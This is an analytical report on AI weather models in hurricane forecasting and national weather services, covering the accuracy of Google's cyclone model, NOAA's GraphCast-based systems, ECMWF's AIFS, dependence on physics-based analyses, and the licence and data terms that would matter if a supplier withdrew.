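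The GFS had its worst Atlantic season in more than two decades, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its five-day forecasts missed by 362 nautical miles, only 16 percent better than a baseline that uses no information about the current weather. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the model's average errors by roughly 20 to 30 percent for forecasts four to seven days ahead, because the GFS wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica.

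But comparing Google's model with the GFS exaggerates what AI contributed. The Google figure is the mean of an ensemble, and averaging cancels some of the errors of the individual forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* acknowledges that this gives an ensemble mean a systematic advantage over a single run such as the GFS. At five days, NOAA's own physics-based ensemble mean missed by 192 nautical miles, which closes nine-tenths of the gap between the GFS and Google's model. At two days, it closes little more than a quarter of the gap, so most of Google's short-range lead must have another cause.

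Several of the people who score Google's model also worked on it. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the paper on it, as did James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center whose running scores supply most of the evidence for 2026. However, the scoring rules are older than the model, and the scores measure distance on a map, which leaves little room for favouritism.

### Wind speed and rapid intensification

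Google's model did not have a similar lead in predicting storm intensity. In the Atlantic, its average intensity error was within one knot of the official forecast's from 24 to 96 hours. Its error was smaller at 36, 48 and 60 hours and larger at 12 and 120. The Center's figures therefore show that Google's model was ahead of the official forecast at only three of the eight lead times, although Local 10 reported that it was ahead at most of them. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at all eight. NOAA's regional hurricane models, which are physics-based, were also more accurate than Google's there from 60 hours onward.

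The near tie was still a surprise, because forecasters had assumed that predicting a hurricane's strength required a very fine grid around its core, and the two leading global physics-based models did poorly. In two-day forecasts of Atlantic storms, the average wind speed error was 12.3 knots for Google's model, 20.2 for the GFS and 24.3 for ECMWF's model. ECMWF's error was slightly larger than the baseline's.

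The most dangerous errors come from rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. The Center scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

If forecasters predicted four of ten episodes and raised two false alarms, they would score 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected more episodes than the guidance did and had a higher index in both ocean basins. This is good evidence that forecasters improve on the models in general, but little evidence that they improve on Google's, which ran live for only part of the 2025 season. In a comparison for 2025 alone by Mark DeMaria, published by Local 10, Google's ensemble was the best of the probability models at predicting rapid intensification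 two to three days ahead, but it did poorly at shorter lead times.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa was the season's most destructive storm and the one most often cited as evidence of the skill of Google's model. It hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. A week earlier it had been a weak tropical storm in light steering winds, and the models disagreed widely about where it would go.

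The official forecasts for Melissa were unusually good. Five days before landfall, when the storm's winds were only 40 knots, the Center predicted that it would reach category 4 over western Jamaica, according to slides by Brad Reinhart, a senior forecaster there (*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*). The position forecast four days before landfall was off by 11 nautical miles, and Jamaica had nearly three days' notice of a category 5 landfall. Google's model provided the most accurate track guidance, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast and well ahead of every other individual model. For intensity, the official forecast was more accurate than all the guidance through 96 hours.

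Forecasters consulted the model and mentioned it in many of their forecast discussions, the short texts in which they explain their reasoning, particularly during Melissa, as Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reported. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then the Center's science and operations officer, said that AI models settled early on Melissa's likely track and intensity and complemented the physics-based guidance. But he called Melissa "just one example" and said that traditional models had done better on other occasions.

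Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the Center make a historic forecast and issue an advance warning. The official track forecast was about as accurate as Google's, while most other models were far off, which is consistent with that claim. But this does not show how much worse the forecast would have been without Google's model, because forecasters also had aircraft observations, other models and their own judgement. Their intensity forecasts were more accurate than the model's, so they can't simply have copied it.

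### What Google has agreed to provide

Google supplies its forecasts under a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that NOAA uses for joint work with companies. According to NOAA's outline of the terms, Google provides "near-real-time" cyclone forecasts for evaluation, improvement and integration into NOAA's systems, and runs a website, Weather Lab, where forecasters can view them. NOAA provides data and output from its own models, and routinely evaluates new versions of Google's models.

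NOAA's announcement contains no delivery deadline, minimum reliability or notice period before Google could stop. These omissions would be odd in a contract for an operational service but are less surprising in one for research. The Center works to a stricter standard. Its staff must continue through a category 5 storm, and its Miami headquarters has concrete walls ten inches thick, according to *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025). Cangialosi and colleagues report that some AI systems were still under development in 2025 and that their forecasts did not arrive consistently enough for routine use. They don't name those systems, though Google's model was available often enough to qualify for their comparison.

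Google can also change the model during a season. In September 2025, a month before Melissa, it updated the part that locates and follows storms, and Local 10 reported that this seemed to improve the forecasts. The 2025 scores therefore combine results from two versions. Google changed the model again in 2026, adding the 1,000-member ensembles. Frequent upgrades improve accuracy, but they make it harder for forecasters to learn how a model tends to perform. Franklin told Michigan Public that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster," and Hogsett said that fully evaluating a new model's skill and reliability takes a long time.

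### The 2026 season

All accuracy figures for 2026 are preliminary. The Center's final scores for 2025 appeared the following March, after staff had finished reconstructing each storm.

Franklin's running scores to 6 September covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google's model had the most accurate track forecasts of all the guidance he included, and its five-day track errors were as much as 30 percent smaller than the official forecast's, according to Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were more accurate than both. Franklin's comparison left out ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI counterpart, AIFS, so it did not test Google's model against its strongest public rival.

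The season was also much busier in the eastern Pacific than in the Atlantic. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias. Isaias did not become a hurricane until 7 October, so Franklin's September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them major, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). A combined score for 2026 therefore mostly measures performance in the Pacific, where Google's model had already done best at long range in 2025.

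Hurricane Lowell reached category 5 and passed close to the western Hawaiian islands in September. Google's model had much smaller track errors for Lowell than any competitor, including the official forecast. But its early forecasts jumped erratically from one run to the next, far more than the Center's did, a weakness that average errors don't show. In the 72 hours before the storm's closest approach, the model's predicted track shifted well to the east and suddenly threatened Kauaʻi and Niʻihau with a direct hit.

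An emergency manager who orders an evacuation based on one forecast has a practical problem if the next one moves the storm away, even if the second is more accurate. Forecasters therefore adjust the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one forecast to the next than those of the GFS, ECMWF's model or HCCA. Lowry notes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, so part of Google's lead over the official forecast may reflect that choice.

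Isaias was a better test of the alternatives to Google, because NOAA and ECMWF both had AI ensembles running. It made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a category 2 hurricane. Physics-based models had at first favoured a weaker, slower storm farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving the Center in June, scored the ensembles with the fair energy score. This score applies the CRPS to positions on a map, and lower is better. The "fair" version removes the advantage of having more members, so a 1,000-member ensemble can be compared with one of 50.

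*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) presents preliminary results from HurriLab, in which all current versions of Google's model nearly tied for first. ECMWF's AI ensemble came next, followed by NOAA's, and both physics-based ensembles trailed far behind. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles were late by a day or more.

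Google's model did less well on the storm's intensity. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told NPR that the official forecast, which blends several models, had been better (Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). As of mid-October, Google's model was still ahead of the official track forecast across all the basins in Franklin's preliminary scores.

### If Google's forecasts stopped

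Google's model leads other forecasts in track scores. The public depends on it to the extent that official forecasts would be worse without it. The difference depends on how much weight forecasters give the model and what they would use instead. Forecasters could test this directly by predicting the same storms with and without the model, but the published scores allow only rough estimates.

The 2025 results suggest that official forecasts would have been only slightly less accurate that season without Google's model. AI guidance was not part of the official consensus models when the season began, according to FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*, so HCCA is a rough guide to what forecasters could have relied on instead. If the Center had issued HCCA's track, its average error would have grown by 5 to 9 percent in five of the six columns of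 the table above and fallen by 4 percent in the other. Even this comparison may overstate the loss of accuracy, because forecasters can often improve on a consensus. The official forecast was also less accurate than Google's in most columns, so forecasters did not follow the model closely.

Losing Google's model could do more harm as forecasters give it more weight. TechFeed (2026) reports a simulation in which adding the model to the Center's consensus aids improved track forecasts by 28 percent and intensity forecasts by about 6 percent. If forecasters relied on this combination and then lost Google's contribution, their track errors would rise by about 39 percent (1 ÷ 0.72) and their intensity errors by about 6 percent. The consensus would also be a weaker fallback than its 2025 scores imply, because Google's forecasts would have contributed to its accuracy.

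But this higher estimate assumes that no other AI model would replace Google's. In 2025, AIFS also had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to a chart by Franklin and DeMaria that Local 10 published. ECMWF's and NOAA's AI ensembles later ranked second and third for Isaias. Forecasters therefore already have working public substitutes for Google's track forecasts. Without Google's model, they would lose the difference in accuracy between first and second place rather than all of the improvement from AI.

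AIFS had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity in 2025, so it was no substitute for that purpose. ECMWF has since found a way to correct its intensity forecasts. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) left AIFS unchanged and trained a second, smaller system to predict its errors from the forecast track and intensity and the conditions around the storm. They trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025. Before correction, AIFS forecast winds that were almost 29 knots too weak on average. The correction reduced this bias to about 2 knots and cut the average error by roughly two-thirds, to around 11 knots.

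That result was statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's FNV3, the name the cyclone model ran under live in 2025, according to kashif's *WeatherNext Cyclones*. In cases of rapid intensification, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23. These tests used past storms. In August 2026 the correction was still a prototype for single forecasts, and ECMWF had not yet put it into real-time use or trained a version for its ensemble. Until it does, forecasters who lost Google's intensity guidance would fall back on NOAA's regional models and the consensus aids, which matched or beat Google's model in parts of both seasons.

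The Center could also run Google's model itself, since Google released the weights in August 2026. A single Google chip takes about a minute per forecast, so it could produce a 50-member ensemble in about 50 minutes. The Center would still need ECMWF's analysis to start each forecast and staff to keep the system running through the season.

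## What national weather services run

The National Hurricane Center receives finished forecasts from Google, but most of the large weather services that use AI run the models themselves. NOAA started from weights that Google DeepMind had trained. Canada's weather service took DeepMind's published code and did the training itself. Several European services needed only published ideas and commercial chips from companies.

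| Agency | AI system | What it took from companies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Hurricane Center | Google's cyclone model | Finished forecasts | In use since 2025 |
| NOAA, global models | AIGFS, AIGEFS, HGEFS | GraphCast's weights | Operational since December 2025 |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | GEML | GraphCast's design and code | Operational since May 2026 |
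| ECMWF | AIFS | Ideas and chips | Operational since 2025 |
| DWD, Germany | AICON | Ideas and chips | Operational since March 2026 |
| MET Norway | Bris | Ideas and chips | Entering production |
| Met Office, UK | FastNet | Ideas and chips | Research |

A list like this is good evidence of what each agency uses, but it doesn't show how much worse the agency's forecasts would become if a supplier withdrew. How an agency built its model does show which parts it already has and which it would have to replace.

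### NOAA's models built on GraphCast

NOAA put three global AI systems into operation in December 2025. AIGFS, the AI counterpart of the GFS, makes a single forecast. AIGEFS, the AI counterpart of the physics-based GEFS, is a 31-member ensemble. HGEFS combines the members of AIGEFS and the GEFS into one 62-member ensemble.

NOAA's developers made AIGFS by fine-tuning GraphCast's weights, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. The developers had to build new training software and used cloud computing. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, they gave the model NOAA's analyses as input and trained it to match a mixture of NOAA analyses, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. The fine-tuning helped most when forecasts started from a GFS analysis, which differs slightly from the European data originally used to train GraphCast.

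AIGFS runs four times a day on a 28-kilometre grid with 13 levels. It finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, according to the NOAA announcement carried in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. It uses 99.7 percent less computing than the GFS, but part of that reduction comes from its coarser grid, since the GFS runs at 13 kilometres. AIGEFS uses about 91 percent less computing than the GEFS at the same resolution.

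NOAA's statements about the skill of AIGEFS conflict. In its announcement, NOAA says AIGEFS adds 18 to 24 hours of forecast skill, which would make its eight-day forecast about as good as the GEFS's seven-day one, but also says the two ensembles are comparable. Wang and colleagues also found them comparable, while NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* repeats the claim of an extra day. In June 2026, NOAA opened public pages with running scores for AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS, so outsiders can now check the claims, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026).

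The evidence for HGEFS is more consistent. Wang and colleagues found that it outperformed both its halves on all major atmospheric variables, including temperature and wind near the ground. Some of that gain comes from having more members. For a well-calibrated ensemble of M members, the expected CRPS is proportional to 1 + 1/M, so going from 31 to 62 members lowers it by about 1.6 percent. Any further gain has to come from combining two models that make different mistakes. The combination also gives NOAA a fallback, because the GEFS would keep running if the AI half failed.

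Hurricane intensity remained a weak point of AIGFS, as in NOAA's early trials with GraphCast, and HGEFS was also worse at it than the GEFS. Part of the cause was the blurring that comes from training on squared error. Take weather patterns of one particular size, and let A be their typical strength in reality, B their strength in the forecast, and r the correlation between the two. Then:

mean squared error = A² + B² − 2rAB

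This is smallest when B = rA. Once the correlation has fallen to 0.5, a model trained this way does best by making the patterns half as strong as they really are.

On 27 July 2026 NOAA replaced this loss with one calculated on spherical harmonics, which are waves of different sizes that add up to a global map. This kind of loss can penalise a forecast whose waves are too weak at any size. NOAA staff also fine-tuned the model on four years of NOAA analyses and trained it on forecasts out to 72 hours. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) attributes better forecasts of cyclone intensity and rainfall, and less blurring, to the combined changes. The *Change Log*, however, dates the new loss to the December version. The July date is more plausible, since NOAA's launch announcement listed cyclone intensity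 as a fault to be fixed in later versions.

NOAA staff corrected a known fault in a company's model about seven months after launch. Licence terms aside, if Google DeepMind withdrew GraphCast tomorrow, NOAA would still have the weights, the training software and people who know how to use them, and its forecasts the next day would be no different. But it would not have Google DeepMind's later work, such as the cyclone model that outranked NOAA's AI ensemble for Hurricane Isaias.

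### Rebuilding without Google's weights

NOAA has already built a possible replacement for AIGFS that doesn't use Google's weights. It developed the model under Project EAGLE, its programme for testing AI models in near real time, using Anemoi, an open-source toolkit from ECMWF and European national services for preparing data and training and running models. According to NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?*, staff trained the model on 45 years of ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on four years of NOAA's analyses. It has the same resolution as AIGFS and generates the same products, so users would probably need to change little if NOAA adopted it.

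The switch was clearly possible, but the effort it took is harder to judge. NOAA's first EAGLE demonstrations, in May 2025, used GraphCast, and Frolov and colleagues wrote that year that they expected future models to use Anemoi. The rebuilt single-forecast model existed by the second half of 2026, so the change took at most about 18 months. NOAA gives no figure for the computing or staff time. NOAA was also under no pressure, since AIGFS kept running throughout. An agency that had just lost its model might switch faster, but one with few AI specialists might be unable to switch at all.

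The ensemble replacement is taking longer. NOAA has trained an Anemoi version on 42 years of ERA5 and four and a half years of its own analyses, but is still trying to improve that version's forecasts. Until the replacements go into operation, AIGFS and AIGEFS will continue to use weights derived from Google DeepMind's. The replacements would themselves rely on ECMWF, a public body to which the United States does not belong, for both the Anemoi toolkit and ERA5.

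NOAA is also developing regional AI models. HRRRCast, from one of its research laboratories, uses the same fine grid as NOAA's hourly physics-based model for the continental United States. Nested-EAGLE, built with Anemoi, covers the globe at a resolution of about 25 kilometres and the continental United States at 6 or 15 kilometres.

Canada has similarly moved away from Google's weights. In *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, Subich (2024) adapted GraphCast to the analyses of the national weather service, Environment and Climate Change Canada. He had a limited computing budget and only about two years of suitable data, because the service had overhauled its system in 2019. The adapted model still significantly outperformed both the original GraphCast and the service's physics-based forecast. A mid-sized service can therefore adapt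 a company's weights with limited data and computing power.

The Canadian service, however, trained its own weights for daily use. Its model, GEML, uses GraphCast's open-source code. According to Separovic, who presented the work at an ECMWF workshop, the service trained the model first on ERA5 for 1979 to 2015, then on ECMWF's analyses for 2016 to 2018, and then on Canadian analyses for 2019 to 2023.

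GEML doesn't replace the Canadian physics-based model but steers it, through a method called spectral nudging. While the physics-based model runs, the system keeps pulling its large-scale patterns gently towards GEML's:

adjusted pattern = physics-based pattern + g × (GEML pattern − physics-based pattern)

Here g is a small fraction. Smaller features, such as those that produce heavy rain or severe storms, still develop according to the physical equations. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) says that the hybrid supplies all the variables its meteorologists use every day. The service could easily remove GEML by setting g to zero. It would lose the improvement from AI but still have its ordinary forecast. Fortier (2025) expected another model, PARADIS, to replace the nudging method by the end of 2026.

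### ECMWF and the services that share its toolkit

ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 and its own analyses, so no company controls the weights. In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) compares AIFS's improvement over physics-based models to ten years of ordinary research and development. Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, also uses AIFS forecasts in its flood forecasts.

A fault in 2025 showed how closely an AI model depends on the analysis it starts from. The single-forecast version of AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any weather system, which ECMWF staff nicknamed "rain pox". One cause, according to ECMWF (2026), was a change in the soil moisture values that AIFS received from a new version of ECMWF's physics-based system. ECMWF trained a corrected version of AIFS and put it into operation on 31 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

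The other problem arose when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026. The upgrade improved the modelling of sea ice and strengthened the link between ocean and atmosphere, and the analyses became more accurate. But when staff started AIFS from the new analyses, its forecasts became significantly worse, because the network had learned from the old analyses. ECMWF had to retrain AIFS so that version 2 could launch on the same day as the upgrade.

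*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team did it. They had only five months of trial analyses from the new system. When they used these alone for a final round of training, the network either overfitted, learning the particulars of those months rather than general patterns, or learned too little. Mixing the new analyses with older ones worked better, but errors in Arctic surface temperature were still about 30 percent larger in places than before when the team scored each version against its own starting analyses. The deterioration was less evident against direct observations.

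Any national service that starts a downloaded model from an ECMWF analysis faces the same risk, and a service that cannot retrain the model would have to wait for someone else to release a new version. AIFS users are fairly well placed because ECMWF publishes the weights of every operational version, and a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory can run the single-forecast model, according to ECMWF's *Anemoi*.

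ECMWF had also been running four outside models as experiments: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora. It by then had no operational need for them, and on the day of the May 2026 upgrade it stopped running them and removed their forecasts from its online charts. Forecasters elsewhere who had used those charts to view company models lost that source because a public body had changed its service, although they could still run open models themselves.

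National services share much of the work of building AI models through Anemoi. *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* (Ehlert, 2026) describes a project in which ECMWF and 17 national services divide up the research, share trained models and use ECMWF's processors. They also share training-ready data. Converting a weather archive into a form that a processor can read quickly involves terabytes of data, so they do it once and copy the result between seven computing centres. The catalogue holds more than 800 datasets and takes up about a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

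Germany's weather service, DWD, was among the first national services to put an Anemoi model into operation. It began running its global model, AICON, regularly in September 2025 for evaluation, research and training, and officially launched it on 2 March 2026 (*Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). weather.us, a private forecasting site, reports that AICON starts a new forecast every three hours on the same 13-kilometre grid as DWD's physics-based global model, though with only 13 vertical levels. Norway's Bris forecasts regional weather in finer detail. Within two years, its developers moved from single forecasts to ensembles that are competitive with those of physics-based systems and use much less computing power.

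Not every service in the project is self-sufficient. Ehlert reports that some have established systems for training and running models while others are developing the tools, and that staff still do much of the data preparation and checking by hand. Training large models also takes more computing than some centres can easily fit around their existing work.

Britain's Met Office has moved more slowly. It developed FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and trained it on ERA5. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes FastNet as comparable in accuracy to the agency's physics-based Global Model but "not yet operational". Like NOAA, the Met Office used a loss function based on spherical harmonics to reduce blurring, and tests on Hurricane Ian and Storm Ciarán gave stronger and more realistic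 peak winds.

The comparison with the Global Model mainly concerns large weather patterns. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global* gives the released version's grid spacing as about 104 kilometres and reports that the developers scored forecasts on an even coarser grid. The card also rules out using this release for operational forecasts or public warnings. The next version will use Anemoi. The Met Office relies on a company much more directly for computing, because its supercomputer runs in the cloud in partnership with Microsoft. That arrangement also covers the physics-based forecasts, so building its own AI model does little to reduce the Met Office's dependence on Microsoft.

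### Why physics-based models still run

Every agency in the table still runs physics-based models or uses their output. The most immediate reason is that forecasts need an analysis to start from. ECMWF says AIFS has a "hard dependency" on data assimilation, which needs the physics-based model, and AIGFS starts from NOAA's analysis. If either agency switched off its physics-based system today, its AI model would have no analysis to start from.

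ECMWF's prototype that forecasts directly from observations could eventually remove this constraint. ECMWF is developing it partly so that upgrading either its physics-based or its AI system no longer requires work on the other. But in November 2026 the prototype used only a limited subset of the available observations, and ECMWF does not yet regard AI systems that work without an analysis as proven for operational use.

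Physics-based models also produce forecasts that the AI models don't. ECMWF told its users in 2026 that only the physics-based system could provide the full range of forecast products at the resolution they require. The difference is largest for local storms. AIGFS forecasts at six-hour intervals on a 28-kilometre grid, which is too coarse to represent a single thunderstorm. NOAA's new hourly regional model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, has a 3-kilometre grid, and its ensemble can estimate the chance of severe hail or a flash flood (NOAA, 2026).

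The Met Office expects to blend the two approaches mainly because of extreme weather. It argues that AI models do not fully capture the underlying physics and may therefore struggle with rare events. The tests on record-breaking weather support this concern for single forecasts but much less for ensembles, at least for heat. The Met Office also expects to need supercomputers to generate the data that future AI models learn from. DWD was similarly cautious. Prill (2025) described AICON as a complement to the existing model and said its skill was "still evolving".

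Running both kinds of model gives each agency a fallback if its AI model fails or a supplier withdraws. The fallback would be weaker for some purposes, as the GFS's hurricane tracks in 2025 showed, but it would be available immediately. To keep it, the agency has to continue paying for the supercomputer and specialist staff that AI was supposed to make less necessary.

ECMWF's plans contain no retirement date for its physics-based model. ECMWF will give the model a technical update in the second quarter of 2027 and a larger scientific one once its next supercomputer is in service. The American, British, Canadian and German announcements also present AI as an addition to physics-based forecasting and give no end date for physics-based models. According to Wulfeck (2026), in *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*, NOAA retired the North American Mesoscale system, a well-known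 physics-based model that had run since around 2005, in November 2026. Its replacement, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, is also physics-based.

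## Licences and terms

NOAA's copy of GraphCast's weights protects AIGFS against a withdrawal of the model only if the licence lets NOAA keep using them. A weather service that receives only finished forecasts depends instead on the supplier's terms of service.

### Licences for weights

A licence for weights is permission to copy and use a file. Google uses standard licences for its open weather models, Apache 2.0 for the code and Creative Commons for the weights. CC BY 4.0 permits any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the owner. CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 also requires credit, but it bars use that is mainly for commercial gain and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to put it under the same licence. All these licences are irrevocable for users who keep to the conditions. The owner can take down the files or release its next model under stricter terms, but those users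 may keep using the copies they already have.

Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the weights of GraphCast and GenCast under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, and those terms still applied in early 2026. Google now lists the same weights under the less strict CC BY 4.0. It had already loosened the terms for NeuralGCM, another of its atmospheric models. That change removed the ban on commercial use but kept the share-alike condition, according to the NeuralGCM team's *NeuralGCM update* (2024).

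A ban on commercial use matters little to a national weather service that only issues free forecasts and warnings, but more to one that also sells tailored forecasts, for example to airlines. The share-alike condition could have affected AIGFS, because NOAA fine-tuned GraphCast's weights while the older licence applied. Unless NOAA had separate permission, it could have shared the adapted weights with another service only under the same non-commercial terms.

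NVIDIA (2026) describes its Earth-2 models and PhysicsNeMo, its software for training them, as open source. The Next Platform reports that they are available on the public sites GitHub and Hugging Face for commercial and non-commercial use. ECMWF licenses AIFS forecasts under CC BY 4.0 and releases them free of charge as soon as the model produces them. Because its server sometimes reaches capacity, ECMWF encourages users to download from other platforms.

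| Model | Owner | Code licence | Weights licence | Commercial use | Training code | Training data | Live forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, GenCast | Google DeepMind | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0; formerly CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Yes; formerly no | Yes | ERA5, ECMWF analyses | Run a copy; Google's feed ended in July 2026 |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Model code and demonstration notebooks | ERA5, ECMWF analyses | Run a copy, or request Google's feed |
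| WeatherNext 3 | Google | Closed | Closed | Forecasts only, with limits | Closed | ERA5, ECMWF analyses, satellites, weather stations, cyclone records | Request Google's feed |
| Earth-2 family | Nvidia | Open source | Open source | Yes | Yes | ERA5 for FourCastNet; satellite images for short-range storm forecasts | Run a copy |
| AIFS | ECMWF | Open source | Open | Yes, for forecasts | Yes | ERA5, ECMWF analyses | Free from ECMWF |
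| AIGFS | NOAA | Built on GraphCast | Derived from GraphCast's | Yes, for forecasts | NOAA's own | ERA5, NOAA and ECMWF analyses | Free from NOAA |

Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora have also run outside their owners' control, in ECMWF's experiments.

### The August 2026 release

On 6 August 2026 Google DeepMind released the code and weights of its cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, and its general model, WeatherNext 2. According to Google DeepMind, WeatherNext Cyclones is the model that ran during the 2025 hurricane season, and WeatherNext 2 is a later update that went into operation that October. Google's *Release notes* mention only a compact version, WeatherNext 2-mini, but its list of open models also includes the full-resolution ones. The code is licensed under Apache 2.0 and everything else under CC BY 4.0, so a national weather service may use these models in its daily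 forecasts and sell the results.

Google may not have been using the released weights for its live forecasts when it published them. It had already changed its cyclone forecasts for the 2026 season, and it didn't say whether they came from the same weights. Within a month of the release, it also launched WeatherNext 3. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that the new model's cyclone forecasts are substantially better than those of the model Google had just released. They trained the production version of the new model on data up to 30 June 2026, five weeks before the older model's release, so Google was probably close to finishing the new model by then.

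The release of WeatherNext Cyclones allows the Hurricane Center, or any other agency, to keep a copy of the model permanently. The model outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts at short range in 2025. The Center had used it for a full season before it could keep a copy.

### What an agency can do with open weights

An agency with the weights can run the model on its own schedule. In *WeatherNext 2*, a version of the model converted for a widely used software library, kashif reports that each ensemble member needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and that one six-hour step took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a 15-day forecast of 60 steps would take 96 minutes. A 50-member ensemble would take 80 hours on the same machine, which is too slow for a daily forecast, so the agency would need to own or rent AI chips.

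The agency can also test the model on the weather that matters most in its own country. A Caribbean service could rerun the forecasts for a dozen past hurricanes and check the predicted wind against measurements at its own stations. The fairest tests would use storms from 2025 onward, because the developers trained the released WeatherNext 2 weights on data through 2024. If the tests revealed a consistent error, the agency could try to correct it by fine-tuning the model, as the Canadian weather service did with GraphCast.

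Running the model also requires a current analysis of the atmosphere, which the licence for the weights does not cover. Open-Meteo's *Exploring GraphCast* explains that running GraphCast live once required a costly commercial licence for ECMWF's real-time data. ECMWF later opened the data at the resolution GraphCast needs. Before then, the fee charged by ECMWF, a public body, may have been as much of an obstacle as Google's non-commercial licence for a business that wanted live forecasts from the downloaded model.

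Open weights don't come with future fixes, and WeatherNext 2 already needs one. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system on 12 May 2026, which changed the analyses that WeatherNext 2 starts from. In July, Google warned in its *Model deprecation* notice that the model might lose some accuracy as a result. Google was considering an update, possibly called WeatherNext 2.1, but had not committed to a date. After launching WeatherNext 3, Google recommended that users switch to the new model instead, because it had been trained on data from the upgraded system.

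That advice is of little use to an agency that wants to run its own copy, because the recommended replacement is closed. The agency would have to fine-tune WeatherNext 2 on the new analyses itself. Rasp and colleagues had just over five months of data from the new system, including trial data from before the upgrade, and a similar amount had not been enough on its own to retrain AIFS. An agency attempting the same repair would need staff who could recognise that they might have too little data.

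Training code makes such repairs easier. The GraphCast package includes code for training and running the model, and directs users to the ERA5 data. Google describes the WeatherNext 2 package as model code, weights and demonstration notebooks, with no mention of training code. A capable team could write that code from the published papers, much as NOAA wrote its own to fine-tune GraphCast, but a small weather service probably couldn't do it quickly.

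The weights also don't explain why the model works, and an agency that downloads it today will be using a system its developers don't fully understand. Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how a model with a 28-kilometre grid predicts hurricane intensity so well, and hopes outside scientists will help answer it. Open weights let those scientists change the inputs and see how the forecast responds.

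### The terms for WeatherNext 3

Users of WeatherNext 3 receive forecasts but not the model's weights. They apply for access through a form, and Google typically approves requests within five to seven business days. They need a Google account but no paid contract. The complete 64-member ensemble is available through Google Cloud Storage, while Google's data-analysis services, BigQuery and Earth Engine, carry only summaries such as averages and percentiles.

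The live forecasts come under Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025). In the version of 3 June 2025, the licence is free but revocable, and Google keeps wide powers to change the arrangement:

- Google may change or discontinue the data at its sole discretion. It promises only to try to give reasonable notice.
- It may introduce reasonable fees with at least one month's written notice.
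- New terms normally take effect after 14 days. Changes made for legal reasons, or because of a change in functionality, take effect immediately.
- Google may suspend or end access if a user breaks the terms or on other serious grounds. A user whose rights Google ends must delete the data and any products based on them, and must tell recipients to stop using those products.
- Google's total liability is limited to $500, even for its own negligence.

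Companies often include such clauses in terms for experimental data that they give away, but terms like these would be a poor basis for public warnings. The restrictions on sharing would also cause problems for a national weather service. Google's terms bar users from publishing unmodified data, and they count a forecast map as unmodified even if the user has recoloured it, cropped it or combined several runs in it. Users may publish a new product if nobody could easily recover the original forecast from it, but they must add a notice that the data are not "intended, validated, or approved for real world use", which would be unsuitable on a flood warning.

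The 2025 terms barred people in Japan, South Korea and Indonesia from using the live data, as well as people in sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. The Japanese, South Korean and Indonesian weather services would have needed separate agreements to use it. Agencies elsewhere could also negotiate one. The US National Hurricane Center, for example, receives Google's forecasts through NOAA's research agreement with the company.

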